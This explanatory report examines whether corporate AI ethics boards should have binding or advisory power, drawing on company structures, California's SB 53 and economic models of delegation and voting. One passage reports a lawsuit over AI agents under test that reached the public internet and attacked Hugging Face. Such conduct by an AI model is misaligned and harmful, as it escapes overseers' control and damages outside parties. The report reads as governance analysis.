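# Binding and advisory authority for corporate AI ethics boards, and how decision rules affect outcomes

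## What an AI ethics board is and what makes its decisions binding

An AI ethics board is a group whose job is to promote ethical or safe conduct at a company that builds or sells artificial intelligence. Some boards rule on individual cases, such as whether a social media post should stay up. Others review products before launch, comment on research plans, or decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. They may be called councils, committees, trusts, or advisory panels, and their powers vary. A few can stop a release, but many can only advise management.

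Shareholders own a company. A board of directors sets its priorities, oversees its risks and can replace the chief executive, who runs the business day to day with other managers. An ethics board has no fixed place in this structure, so someone has to give it any authority it has. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, observe that most ethics boards support, complement or duplicate work that other parts of the company already do.

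An ethics board's decision is binding if a contract, the company's charter, a law or an internal rule requires management to follow it. It is advisory if management may lawfully reject it. A "comply or explain" rule falls between the two, requiring management to either follow the advice or state its reasons for not doing so. An override occurs when management or the directors decide to go ahead despite the ethics board's contrary decision or advice.

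Practitioners often assume that an ethics board will be advisory. BSR's *Five Considerations for Companies Setting up Digital Ethics Advisory Boards*, an undated guide from a consultancy, covers the choice of members, their pay and the size of the board, but not whether management must follow the board's recommendations.

### Four forms

Ethics boards take four main forms, which differ in where the members stand in relation to the company.

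- An outside body under contract is legally separate from the company. An example is Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram.
- An internal committee consists of employees, like Microsoft's Aether Committee, which advises the company's leadership on AI.
- A committee of the board of directors consists of people who already hold legal power over the business, like the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) of OpenAI's nonprofit board, which can halt a model release.
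- A trust that appoints directors works one step further back. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the shareholders, may choose a majority of the company's directors, who then make the decisions.

An outside board is more independent and can hold the company to a contract, but it has to rely on public information and whatever the company chooses to share. Employees on an internal committee know the business better and can ask colleagues for information, but they work for the people they are supposed to restrain, and management can dissolve the committee whenever it likes. Schuett and colleagues think it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. A company can still require managers to obey the committee, but whoever made that rule can usually change it.

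### Five questions to ask of any board

Calling an ethics board "binding" or "advisory" does not fully describe its power. A board's binding authority may cover only something minor, or the chief executive may be able to cancel its decisions the next day. A better description covers what the board may decide, what happens if it does nothing, who may override it and by what vote, whether it may publish, and who can enforce its decisions.

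The scope of the decision matters because boards can hold different kinds of power over the same product. A veto is the power to stop an action, such as a model release, but not to order a different one. A board with only a veto can get another month of testing only by blocking the release until the company does it. A board's power also depends on who can call its meetings. Schuett and colleagues point out that a board cannot respond properly to an emergency if it can meet at short notice only when the company asks.

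The default is what happens if the board does nothing. A model stays unreleased by default if its release needs the board's approval, but is released by default if the board has to act to stop it. The same voting rule can therefore have opposite effects. Suppose a board of ten decides by a qualified majority (a required share of votes above one half) of two thirds, which means seven votes. By withholding their votes, any four members can then block a release that needs the board's approval, or allow one that the board would have to vote to stop.

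Schuett and colleagues warn that a board could be biased toward inaction if it sets too high a majority or quorum, the smallest number of members who must take part for a vote to count. Whether inaction is the cautious outcome depends on what happens by default when the board doesn't act. The number of votes needed also depends on whether the rule counts all members or only those present. On a ten-member board, a simple majority of all members is six votes, but if seven members attend, a simple majority of those present is four.

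Schuett and colleagues suggest an unusual contract term that could let a company's directors override the ethics board only if they reach the same voting majority as the ethics board did. Suppose eight of ten ethics board members vote to halt a release. On a board of seven directors, six would then have to vote to go ahead, compared with four for ordinary business. If the ethics board were unanimous, a single director could keep the halt in place. The rule gives more weight to an ethics board that agrees, which seems sensible, but it might also push members to hide their disagreements. The paper describes the rule in one sentence, with no example of a company that has tried it, and the 2024 journal version leaves it out of the discussion of enforceability.

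Publication matters most for boards that can only advise, since management can reject private advice with few consequences. Schuett and colleagues list several pressures that work without legal force. The board can publish its decision and provoke an outcry. Board members and employees can resign or threaten to, and losing employees is a serious threat to a company short of skilled people. Shareholders can campaign. Nearly all of these pressures depend on someone beyond the board and management learning of the dispute, so a confidentiality clause can weaken an advisory board more than a binding one.

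Enforcement depends on who can act when the company disobeys the board. That may be the board itself, a controlling shareholder, a public official or nobody.

The answers to all five questions describe only formal authority, the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, and a board can have one without the other. If a company withholds information from its ethics board, delays it, or buries the important part in a long document, even a board with a legal veto may approve whatever management proposes. An advisory board that management trusts may decide most questions in practice. Real authority depends heavily on the escalation path, the route by which a concern passes from staff to a body that can act on it.

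### What a contract can do

The most obvious way to make an outside board's decisions binding is a contract in which the company agrees to follow them. If the company refuses, the board can go to court, but a court that finds a breach will usually award money. Schuett and colleagues write that the board cannot force the company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence is "a contractual liability".

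That liability could be small, because damages normally compensate the other party for its loss, and an ethics board loses very little money when a company releases a model against its ruling. The people whom the model might harm are not parties to the contract. The contract can set a penalty in advance, as the paper mentions, but the company has to agree to the amount. Courts sometimes order a party to do what it promised, so the paper's statement is a little too strong as a general rule, but a board could not count on such an order. A contract gives the company a reason to obey the board, partly because breaking a public promise would be embarrassing.

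### Why directors cannot simply hand over the decision

A company that wanted to bind itself more tightly would have to contend with its directors' legal duties. Directors are legally responsible for how the company is run, and they owe fiduciary duties to act loyally and with care. If they promised in advance to obey an outside panel whatever it decided, they would give up some of the judgment that those duties require. How much they may give up depends on the jurisdiction and the company's founding documents. Schuett and colleagues say only that there might be legal limits on how much power a company can transfer.

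Directors' fiduciary duties can limit the commitments a company makes. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, under the control of its nonprofit. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the terms on which the attorney general agreed not to object. Under one term, OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, but even that promise is subject to the directors' fiduciary duties under Delaware law.

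This helps explain two of the four forms. Members of a directors' committee already have a director's duties, so the decision stays with people who are legally responsible for it. A trust that appoints directors changes who makes the decisions without interfering with the directors' judgment.

### Charters and agreements with regulators

A company's founding document, called its charter or certificate of incorporation, can change what its directors have to do. A clause in the charter of OpenAI's for-profit company requires directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI and considers this the most important. However, the directors still make the decisions, and the clause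 limits only the reasons they may act on, which are hard to police. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director who wants to release a model can probably argue that doing so serves that mission.

A charter can also create a special class of shares with rights attached, which is how Anthropic's trust gets its power to elect directors. The 2024 revision of the design paper distinguishes more sharply between such rights and contractual ones. It says that rights under company law would typically be enforceable, whereas a broken contract leads only to compensation, and it praises Anthropic's trust for this reason. However, the trust can enforce only its choice of directors, who still decide whether to hold back a model.

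Charters can be amended, so their strength depends on who must agree to the changes. OpenAI's for-profit company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the article that states its mission. The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of mission.

An agreement with a regulator gives someone outside the company the power to go to court. In its agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI confirmed that the SSC may require safety measures, including halting a release. The San Francisco Superior Court hears any disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. California had unusual leverage because its attorney general supervises charitable assets and a nonprofit controls OpenAI. An ordinary company would not have needed the attorney general's consent.

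The agreement also has limits: the nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice before materially changing the committee's authority, but the agreement does not require it to obtain permission. Delaware's terms are similar on this point. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

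OpenAI's committee also gets authority from a contract, in which the for-profit company gives it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The nonprofit appoints the for-profit's directors and can remove them, which is a stronger threat than a claim for damages, the usual remedy for breach of contract. But the two boards may overlap heavily, because Delaware's terms require only that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors do not sit on the for-profit's board.

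### A statute that enforces the company's own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to write their own safety rules and penalises them for breaking those rules. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text held in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, the full duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

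SB 53 requires such a developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company assesses catastrophic risks, how it reviews those assessments and its safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and which internal governance practices ensure that it follows these processes. The law does not require an ethics board or specify who makes these decisions. But if a company's framework required a committee to approve every high-risk release, a release without that approval would breach the framework and therefore the statute, so a rule that management might otherwise ignore would become a legal obligation.

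The obligation is fairly light. The penalty clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company at the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million in an earlier draft, according to a California Legislature analysis. They also dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030, according to a California Assembly analysis.

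The company may also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This resembles "comply or explain", except that the explanation may come a month after the change, and the provision doesn't require the company to wait before relying on the new rules. An ethics board whose powers exist only in such a framework could lose them through the same kind of change.

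Another difficulty is that a company that writes its own safety rules can write them loosely. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute from February 2026, in which a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The company replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined that risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, and cited the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group in its defence. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law asks companies to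 "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. His description somewhat understates the law's requirements, since a company must also follow its plan.

SB 53 also requires large developers to give employees who handle critical safety risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers or violations. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone accused in the report.

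Companies remain subject to more general laws, which can apply to harm that no internal body prevented. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when AI agents that the company was testing got onto the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the state wants money and a court order against such risky activities. The penalty section of SB 53 does not provide for such an order. OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. If the state wins, a court could restrict OpenAI's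 testing even if an internal committee had approved it.

### The case for binding boards

Schuett and colleagues describe five choices in designing an AI ethics board: what the board is responsible for, what legal structure it has, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and whether those decisions bind the company, and what resources it gets. For each choice, they list options and discuss how these might affect the board's ability to reduce risk. The 2024 journal version of their paper keeps the five headings but changes some of the contents. For example, it adds selecting company directors to the board's possible responsibilities, with Anthropic's trust as the model.

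According to both versions, boards with binding power are probably more effective, and they make a company's commitment to safety more credible. But many companies will oppose creating such a board because it would reduce their own power.

Schuett and colleagues argue from examples and present no data on how often companies followed advice or how releases differed between companies with different kinds of board. Their argument that binding boards do better is plausible, since a company can ignore advice more easily than an obligation. But it depends on a more powerful board getting the same information and cases as a weaker one, and a company might respond to a powerful board by telling it less or narrowing its remit. Schuett and colleagues also think that most of a board's value depends on who its members are and whether they are willing and able to pursue its mission.

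The 2023 paper described Meta's Oversight Board as the only ethics board able to make binding decisions. That was accurate until September 2024, when OpenAI's nonprofit board set out the SSC's authority.

If companies resist binding boards as predicted, the claim about effectiveness will also be harder to test. The few companies that accept a binding board may already be more willing than others to delay a product for safety reasons, so they might release models more cautiously than their competitors even if the board had no effect.

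## What economic theory says about advising versus deciding

The case for binding boards assumes that a board with more power gets the same information as a board with less. Economists have studied this assumption since the early 1980s, mostly with models of two parties who know different facts and want somewhat different things. One has the right to decide and the other can only advise. These models can show what would happen if both parties pursued their own aims intelligently, and which facts about a company would change that outcome, but they can't show what AI companies do in practice.

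### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, showed that one party can have formal authority, the right to decide, while another has real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal, such as a board of directors, and an agent, such as management, can choose among several projects that look alike until someone investigates. Each party chooses how much effort to put into investigating, and more effort gives that party a better chance of learning each project's payoff.

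Suppose the principal has formal authority. If she learns the facts, she picks her own favourite project. If only the agent learns them, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly could be much worse. The agent then has real authority. If neither learns anything, no project goes ahead. The principal's expected payoff is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − the cost of her effort

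where *E* is her chance of becoming informed, *e* is the agent's chance, and *B* is what her favourite project is worth to her. The fraction *α* is the share of that value she gets, on average, from the agent's favourite, so it measures how well their interests match.

Investigating benefits the agent mainly when the principal remains uninformed, since otherwise she can overrule him. The more she investigates, the less he does. If she gives him formal authority, he investigates more and she investigates less. Suppose, for example, that each party's favourite project is worth 1 to that party and 0.5 to the other, and that becoming informed with probability *p* takes *p*² of effort, measured in the same units. When the principal has formal authority, she becomes informed 43% of the time and the agent 29%. When the agent has it, he becomes informed 43% of the time and the principal 29%.

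Ethics board members who expect management to overrule them have less reason to work through a long test report. But giving the board the final decision leaves management with less reason to investigate options that the board may reject.

The discouraging effect applies only when people have to discover something new. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with cases in which everyone knows in advance what counts as misconduct, such as embezzlement, where closer checking makes the agent behave better. Strictness should therefore do little harm when a board is checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, but more when the board relies on staff to look for unfamiliar dangers.

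A veto also does little for a board that can't keep up with its work. In the model, a principal who supervises too many agents learns less about each one and approves more of what they propose. If she can start investigating only after a proposal arrives, she also checks less thoroughly when the product will soon be obsolete, because checking delays its release. This fits AI models, which competitors may overtake within months. Aghion and Tirole note that an agent whose project doesn't suit the principal might delay proposing it to get a more cursory check, although a late proposal could also make her suspicious.

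The default also affects which projects go ahead. In one version of the model, the agent may start a project without approval, and the principal may stop it later at a cost. She stops it only when it is bad enough to justify that cost. By the same reasoning, an ethics board that can withdraw an AI model after launch but can't block the launch would leave some models in use that it would have refused to approve.

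### Advice from a biased expert

An adviser often cannot prove what it tells the decision-maker. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that an expert who wants something slightly different from the decision-maker reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

Suppose the amount of safety testing on a new AI model that would suit management best is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The ethics board's experts know this amount, but management doesn't. Management chooses how much testing to do and loses the square of its error. The board always wants *b* more testing than the amount that is best for management, and management knows this.

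Precise advice can't work here. If management believed whatever number the board gave, the board would add *b* to its true estimate. Management would expect this and subtract *b*, the board would exaggerate further, and the numbers would become uninformative. Vaguer advice can work. A board that wants slightly more than a "medium" amount of testing may still say "medium", because saying "high" would lead to far more testing than it wants.

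For this case, Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course notes, that each range must be 4*b* longer than the one before it. At *b* = 0.05, the difference is 0.2, so at most three ranges fit between 0 and 1, with lengths of about 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. Four would not fit because even if the first had no length, the other three would add up to 1.2.

Management responds to each message by choosing the midpoint of the range that message covers, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. Its average loss is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if it had no advice and always chose 0.5. The advice is least precise at the top, where a single message covers more than half the scale. A board known to favour caution therefore has the most difficulty conveying differences in severity among serious problems.

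At *b* = 0.3, a second range would have to be 1.2 longer than the first, which is impossible. The board's advice therefore conveys no information, so management always chooses 0.5 and has a loss of 0.083. In this example, direct advice becomes uninformative once *b* reaches 0.25.

### When to let the expert decide

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares taking an expert's advice with handing the expert the decision. In the testing example, a board with the power to decide would use everything it knows and choose an amount *b* higher than management wants, so management's loss would always be *b*². At *b* = 0.05 the loss is 0.0025, about a sixth of the loss from taking advice. At *b* = 0.3 it is 0.09, slightly more than the 0.083 management would lose by deciding without any information.

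In this example, delegating the decision gives a smaller loss than taking advice whenever the advice conveys any information. With *N* ranges, the loss from advice is 1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3, which is larger than *b*², the loss from delegation, for any *N* of two or more. Delegation remains better slightly beyond the point where advice becomes useless, until *b* reaches about 0.29. Dessein's general result is that a decision-maker should delegate to a better-informed agent unless their conflict is too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty.

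In theory, management that mostly agrees with its ethics board would benefit from letting the board decide, while management that strongly disagrees would keep control. This is a reason to expect binding boards mainly at companies where management already mostly agrees with the board, so binding authority is least needed.

All these figures measure management's loss and leave out the public's. Suppose the board wants exactly the amount of testing that is best for the public. At *b* = 0.3, letting the board decide raises management's loss from 0.083 to 0.09 but cuts the public's from 0.173 to zero, because management had been choosing without information and aiming for the wrong amount of testing. Management could rationally refuse a change that would harm it slightly and help the public a great deal. A real board may have biases of its own, which would cause the public some loss too.

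### When management holds the information

The testing example assumed the board had better information than management, which suits a panel of specialists advising on a question that managers don't understand. For a model release, management is usually better informed, because it has the test results, the engineers and the launch plans, while the ethics board relies on what management tells it. If the board makes the binding decision, management becomes the biased expert and wants *b* less testing than the board.

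Reversing the direction doesn't change the arithmetic. The table shows the board's average loss under three arrangements. The last uses the best possible binding rule for this kind of problem, which *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) worked out. Under that rule, the board would set a minimum amount of testing, equal to *b* in the first two rows and 0.5 in the third, and let management choose any amount above it.

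| Gap between the two sides (*b*) | Board decides after hearing management | Management decides freely | Management decides above a fixed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.09 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

When the board and management nearly agree, a board that insists on deciding each case does worse by its own standards than one that leaves the decisions to management. At *b* = 0.3, the board gains almost nothing from the power to decide, because it has to impose the same amount of testing on every model. It gains much from deciding without good information only when the conflict is severe.

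The fixed minimum does at least as well as the other two arrangements in every row. Goltsman and colleagues proved more generally that binding recommendations from a neutral third party can never do worse than non-binding ones, since the third party could always impose whatever both sides would have accepted voluntarily. This is good theoretical support for binding authority, but it depends on the third party committing to a rule before hearing the facts. A board that listens to management and then decides as it sees fit gives management the same reason as before to slant its reports. The result favours mandatory safety thresholds set well before anyone knows which model will be close to them.

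Management might also withhold information instead of exaggerating. Aghion and Tirole considered an agent who has information that would make it easier for the principal to investigate. If the principal can overrule him, he shares it only if he would get more from her choosing than he expects from having real authority. With the earlier numbers, he would get 0.5 if she chose, and his chance of being informed is 0.29, so he shares. If each one's favourite project were worth only 0.2 to the other, his chance of being informed would be 0.26, and he would prefer to keep her slightly less informed.

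An agent whom nobody can overrule doesn't have this worry. In the basic model, he always gains from a better-informed principal, because she can offer useful suggestions when he has none. An advisory ethics board might therefore hear about a problem that management would hide from a board with a veto. But if interests match closely and sharing information takes effort, a subordinate may communicate more than an independent agent.

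#### A yes-or-no decision

A release decision is often closer to yes or no than to a point on a scale. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) models this choice. To illustrate with the paper's formulas, suppose half of all proposed releases are harmful. A harmful release gives the board and management a payoff of −2 each, and a good one gives the board 1 and management more than 1. Management sees a test score between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher for good models, while the board learns only whether management recommends the release.

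A board that saw the models' scores would approve those above 0.67. If a good release is worth 2 to management, management recommends every model that scores above 0.5. On average, a recommended model is worth releasing, so the board's best response is to approve them all, and its veto changes nothing. If a good release is worth 6 to management, management would recommend every model that scores above 0.25. The board's best response is then to refuse every release, because a recommendation is too weak a sign that a model is worth releasing.

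When there are only two options and the board knows only what management tells it, a veto either leaves management's choice intact or blocks everything. A veto is more useful when the board has its own evidence. Garfagnini and colleagues found that a decision-maker with some private information does better by hearing the agent's recommendation and keeping the decision than by delegating the borderline cases. Keeping the decision also works better than requiring both sides to vote yes, because an agent who knows that the other side can still refuse votes less cautiously. This supports giving a board with a veto its own testers or direct access to the company's results.

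Economists disagree about whether a principal should keep a veto over an agent's proposals or delegate the decision entirely. Dessein concluded that keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off than full delegation unless the conflict of interest between them is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputed this with a model of investment proposals. In that model, a veto can be better than delegation even when the agent's bias is small, because it deters the agent from proposing certain low-quality projects. For an ethics board, this would mean that a veto could work without ever being used, and that a count of blocked releases would not capture its effect.

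Mylovanov (2004) found that a veto can produce any outcome the agent's incentives allow, if the principal chooses the right default for what happens after a veto. For example, a veto that sends a model back for a month of testing gives management different incentives from one that cancels the release.

#### Getting better information

One way to reduce the information problem without taking away the board's power could be to demand evidence that the board can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models of unverifiable talk from models in which a party can withhold information but not lie. If a release needs the board's approval and the board treats a missing test result as a bad one, management loses the launch by withholding the result, but only if the board knows the test exists.

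Another option is to share control. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) showed that a principal can sometimes get more information about one activity by giving the agent control over a second, complementary one. A board might keep the decision on whether a model can launch but let management choose how to fix a problem. Management would then have less to lose by admitting that the problem exists.

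Who has the power to decide also affects which facts people look for. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication*, an expert who will make the decision learns only what he needs to choose the action he prefers. If he must persuade someone else, he knows that self-serving research will be discounted, so he may gather information that is equally useful to both. Management facing a binding board might therefore share less of what it knows but run tests that are more relevant to the board's concerns.

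### Votes that management may ignore

Management is supposed to learn how strong the case for a proposal is from the votes of an advisory board's members. Levit and Malenko (2011), in *Nonbinding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, studied a similar situation, in which shareholders vote on a proposal that management may reject even if a majority supports it. They found that these votes generally fail to convey shareholders' views when management's interests differ from theirs, whereas binding votes always convey some information.

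A sensible voter considers the situation in which their vote would change the outcome. Say an ethics board has ten advisers, each with some private evidence about a model, and management dislikes delays and will halt the release only if at least nine of them recommend it. An adviser who privately thinks the model is probably safe knows that their vote will matter only if exactly eight of the other nine vote to halt. If eight colleagues have found reasons for concern, they are probably right, so the adviser votes to halt as well. If all ten reason this way, they will all vote to halt whatever their evidence, and management will learn nothing from the result.

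In Levit and Malenko's model, an activist investor who can discipline management, for instance by trying to replace the directors, makes non-binding votes more informative only if the activist's interests conflict substantially with those of the other shareholders. This may be because an activist who is too eager gives doubtful voters a reason to vote no, since a large majority might now push through a bad proposal.

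A regulator, a newspaper or a group of employees ready to act on a vote to halt might play the activist's role for an ethics board. If these outsiders tended to overreact, board members would have to think harder before recommending a halt, and their recommendation would mean more.

Levit and Malenko (2010) also noted that non-binding votes can convey more information than binding ones, so shareholders might prefer them even if they could choose either. The models don't support a general rule that binding votes are more informative. Voting rules inside a board raise further problems, even when all its members want the same thing.

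### The cost of an override

Information matters less if management already knows about the board's objection and intends to release anyway. Its decision then depends on what it would lose by defying the board. In an illustration with invented numbers, the release would bring management a gain of 50, and management proceeds if that gain is larger than the loss from defying the board.

- If the board's advice is secret, ignoring it costs 0, and management proceeds.
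- If the board publishes its advice, ignoring it costs 20 in bad publicity and lost trust. Management still proceeds and comes out 30 ahead.
- If the board publishes a binding decision backed by a contract penalty, defiance costs 60, and management holds the model back.

Publication changes the outcome only for releases worth less than 20. The binding decision stops releases worth up to 60, but management would still override it for one worth 70 unless a court or shareholder could prevent the release.

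A binding board also benefits from the right to publish. Suppose that the 60 that defiance costs management consists of 20 from publicity and a penalty of 40. If the contract kept the dispute confidential, defiance would cost only 40, and management would proceed. Management would also proceed if the decision were public but it expected only an even chance of paying the penalty, since the expected cost would again be 40. For a release worth $50 million, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would add little to the cost of defiance, apart from the publicity of a lawsuit.

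The damage a company suffers from publicity also varies. It would be greater if there were resignations or if customers cared about the board's opinion, and smaller if the board objected to every release and the public stopped listening. An advisory board therefore has a reason to save its public objections for serious cases.

Management may tell the board less if it expects the board to publish what it learns. Horner, Morelli and Squintani studied mediators in conflicts and found that unenforceable recommendations may work as well as binding ones, but only if the mediator can first collect confidential information from each side. A company could reduce management's reason to withhold information by letting the board publish its recommendation and whether management followed it, while keeping test results and security details private.

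### The argument that ethical vetoes must bind

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that ethics review without a binding veto can't prevent harmful uses of AI. They focus mainly on military use, and many of their proposals are for universities and research funders, but the argument would also apply to corporate boards. They want committees to have a protected right to stop the transfer or deployment of a technology when there is a credible risk of weaponisation, mass surveillance or breaches of international law. Research and publication would remain unrestricted.

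They give three reasons why ethics review fails without this power. Responsibility is spread across so many people that nobody has both the authority and the duty to stop a project. Institutions that hold back lose money and influence to competitors that don't. And the paperwork of an ethics review can substitute for changing the decision, which they call "ethics laundering".

A small mathematical model in the appendix expresses these claims. Without a veto, the enforceable share of responsibility is *α*<sup>*n*−1</sup>/*n*, where *n* is the number of people or organisations in the chain and *α* is the chance that each one coordinates. With the default values of six actors and *α* = 0.95, the share is 13%. Competition in the model leads institutions to settle at a restraint level of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model multiplies the enforceable share, the restraint level and the amount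 of review to get the share of harm prevented, so even full review prevents only about 2%. With a veto, the model sets the enforceable share to 100% and restraint to the level the veto requires. If that level is 0.9, full review prevents 90% of the harm.

The improvement follows from the assumption that a veto works. Sahoo and colleagues also state the argument as a logical formula, in which ethical knowledge, a veto and the identification of a credible risk together prevent misuse. But the 2026 model leaves out an effect of the veto itself. Aghion and Tirole's model gives a reason to think that a veto can make the risk harder to identify, because the people who know about it have more to lose by reporting it.

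Adding hidden information weakens the result without overturning it. If the company responds to the veto by disclosing much less, so that effective review falls from 1 to 0.2, the veto still prevents 18% of the harm, about nine times as much as full review without a veto. The veto would do worse only if concealment eliminated more than about 98% of the review. These figures are weak evidence, since Sahoo and colleagues themselves label the default values "magic numbers", but they show that an information problem alone doesn't defeat the case for a veto. How much information a company would withhold is an empirical question.

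The override calculation supports part of the argument. If management loses nothing by ignoring advice, it will do so whenever a release is profitable. Military contracts may also involve conflict so severe that even a poorly informed board gains from having the decision. But the calculation doesn't show that only a veto can work, since published advice would stop some releases.

The competition argument applies less easily to a single company. In the model, every competitor faces the same restraint, whereas one company's ethics board can hold back only that company. Sahoo and colleagues recognise this when they respond to the objection that vetoes would slow innovation by saying that everyone would face equivalent constraints if the system applied universally. A company acting alone would still lose business to its rivals, so it would gain more from an override.

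Sahoo and colleagues propose ways to get information, including audits, deployment reports and protection from retaliation. One of their examples of effective veto power is international inspectors, who they acknowledge relied partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to detect secret nuclear programmes. Yet their procedure for accepting defence grants would have the university's technology transfer office or a grants administrator write the risk memo for the veto committee. Both have an interest in bringing in money, so the committee could depend on a biased expert.

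The same procedure gives the committee 30 days to decide, and the grant goes ahead if it doesn't. In the sample charter for a university committee, a veto needs five votes out of eight, so four abstentions could let a grant through. An incomplete memo could also let one through if it left the committee undecided at the deadline.

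## How voting rules and vetoes change a board's errors: models and laboratory experiments

The members of an ethics board may see different evidence about the same AI model, so the board needs a rule for turning their votes into one decision. The board can err by releasing a dangerous model or by blocking a safe one. Making it easier to block a release usually reduces the first kind of error and increases the second, but the result also depends on how members respond to the rule.

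### The Condorcet jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published what is now called the Condorcet jury theorem. It applies to a group voting between two options, one of which is right. If each member is more likely than not to choose the right one, and one member's mistakes don't make another's more likely, a majority vote is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 84% in a group of five and 92% in a group of eleven.

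The theorem works in reverse if members are wrong more often than right. A five-person board that decides by majority vote is right only 32% of the time if each member is right 40% of the time. Adding members to a board that tends to misjudge an unfamiliar risk would make its decisions worse.

The theorem also assumes that each member votes as their own evidence suggests. People on a real board may have reasons not to.

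### A board of five

Suppose an ethics board has five members, each of whom votes to block a dangerous model with probability 0.7 and a safe one with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The table shows how often the board blocks each kind of model.

| Votes needed to block | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any member has a veto) | 99.8% | 83% |
| 2 | 97% | 47% |
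| 3 (simple majority) | 84% | 16% |
| 4 | 53% | 3% |
| 5 (all must agree) | 17% | 0.2% |

No rule in the table is better than another on both counts. The best choice depends on how common dangerous models are and how much worse it is to release one than to block a safe model. Suppose one proposed model in ten is dangerous. When exactly two of the five members vote to block, the odds are still 21 to 1 that the model is safe, so letting two votes block a release makes sense only if releasing a dangerous model is more than 21 times as bad as blocking a safe one. A single-member veto makes sense only if it is more than 114 times as bad. A simple majority is best if it is between about 4 and 21 times as bad.

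A single-member veto might suit a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the possible harm far exceeds the harm from a delay, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether a chatbot is too rude. A company could use different thresholds for different risks, although someone would then have to decide which risk a model presents.

The voting rule also affects how much one unreliable member can change the outcome. If one of the five always sides with management and votes to release, a board that needs three votes to block stops 65% of dangerous models instead of 84%. A board that must agree unanimously to block stops none, so management needs to win over only one person. If any single member can veto a release, the same person makes almost no difference, because the other four still stop 99% of dangerous models. But under that rule, a member who always votes to block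 could stop every release.

### Defaults and absent members

If the five-member board needs four votes to block a release, it stops 53% of dangerous models and 3% of safe ones. If it instead needs four votes to approve a release, it stops 97% of dangerous models and 47% of safe ones.

Under a simple majority rule, the default makes no difference when all five members vote, because they can't tie, but it matters a great deal when some are absent. The next table shows the results when only three attend.

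| Rule with three members present | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Three votes needed to block | 34% | 3% |
| Majority of those present needed to block | 78% | 22% |
| Three votes needed to approve | 97% | 66% |
| Quorum of four, release by default | 0% | 0% |
| Quorum of four, wait by default | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, two absences turn a majority rule into a unanimity rule, because all three members present have to agree. Dangerous models are then more likely to be released than not. Whoever schedules the meeting could therefore affect the result by choosing a date when some members can't attend.

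A quorum prevents a small group from deciding for the whole board, but it also lets members block a decision by staying away. If a release goes ahead by default when the board makes no decision, two members who favour it could prevent a quorum of four by not attending. A charter could address this by letting substitutes vote or by delaying the release until enough members have met.

### Five votes from one briefing

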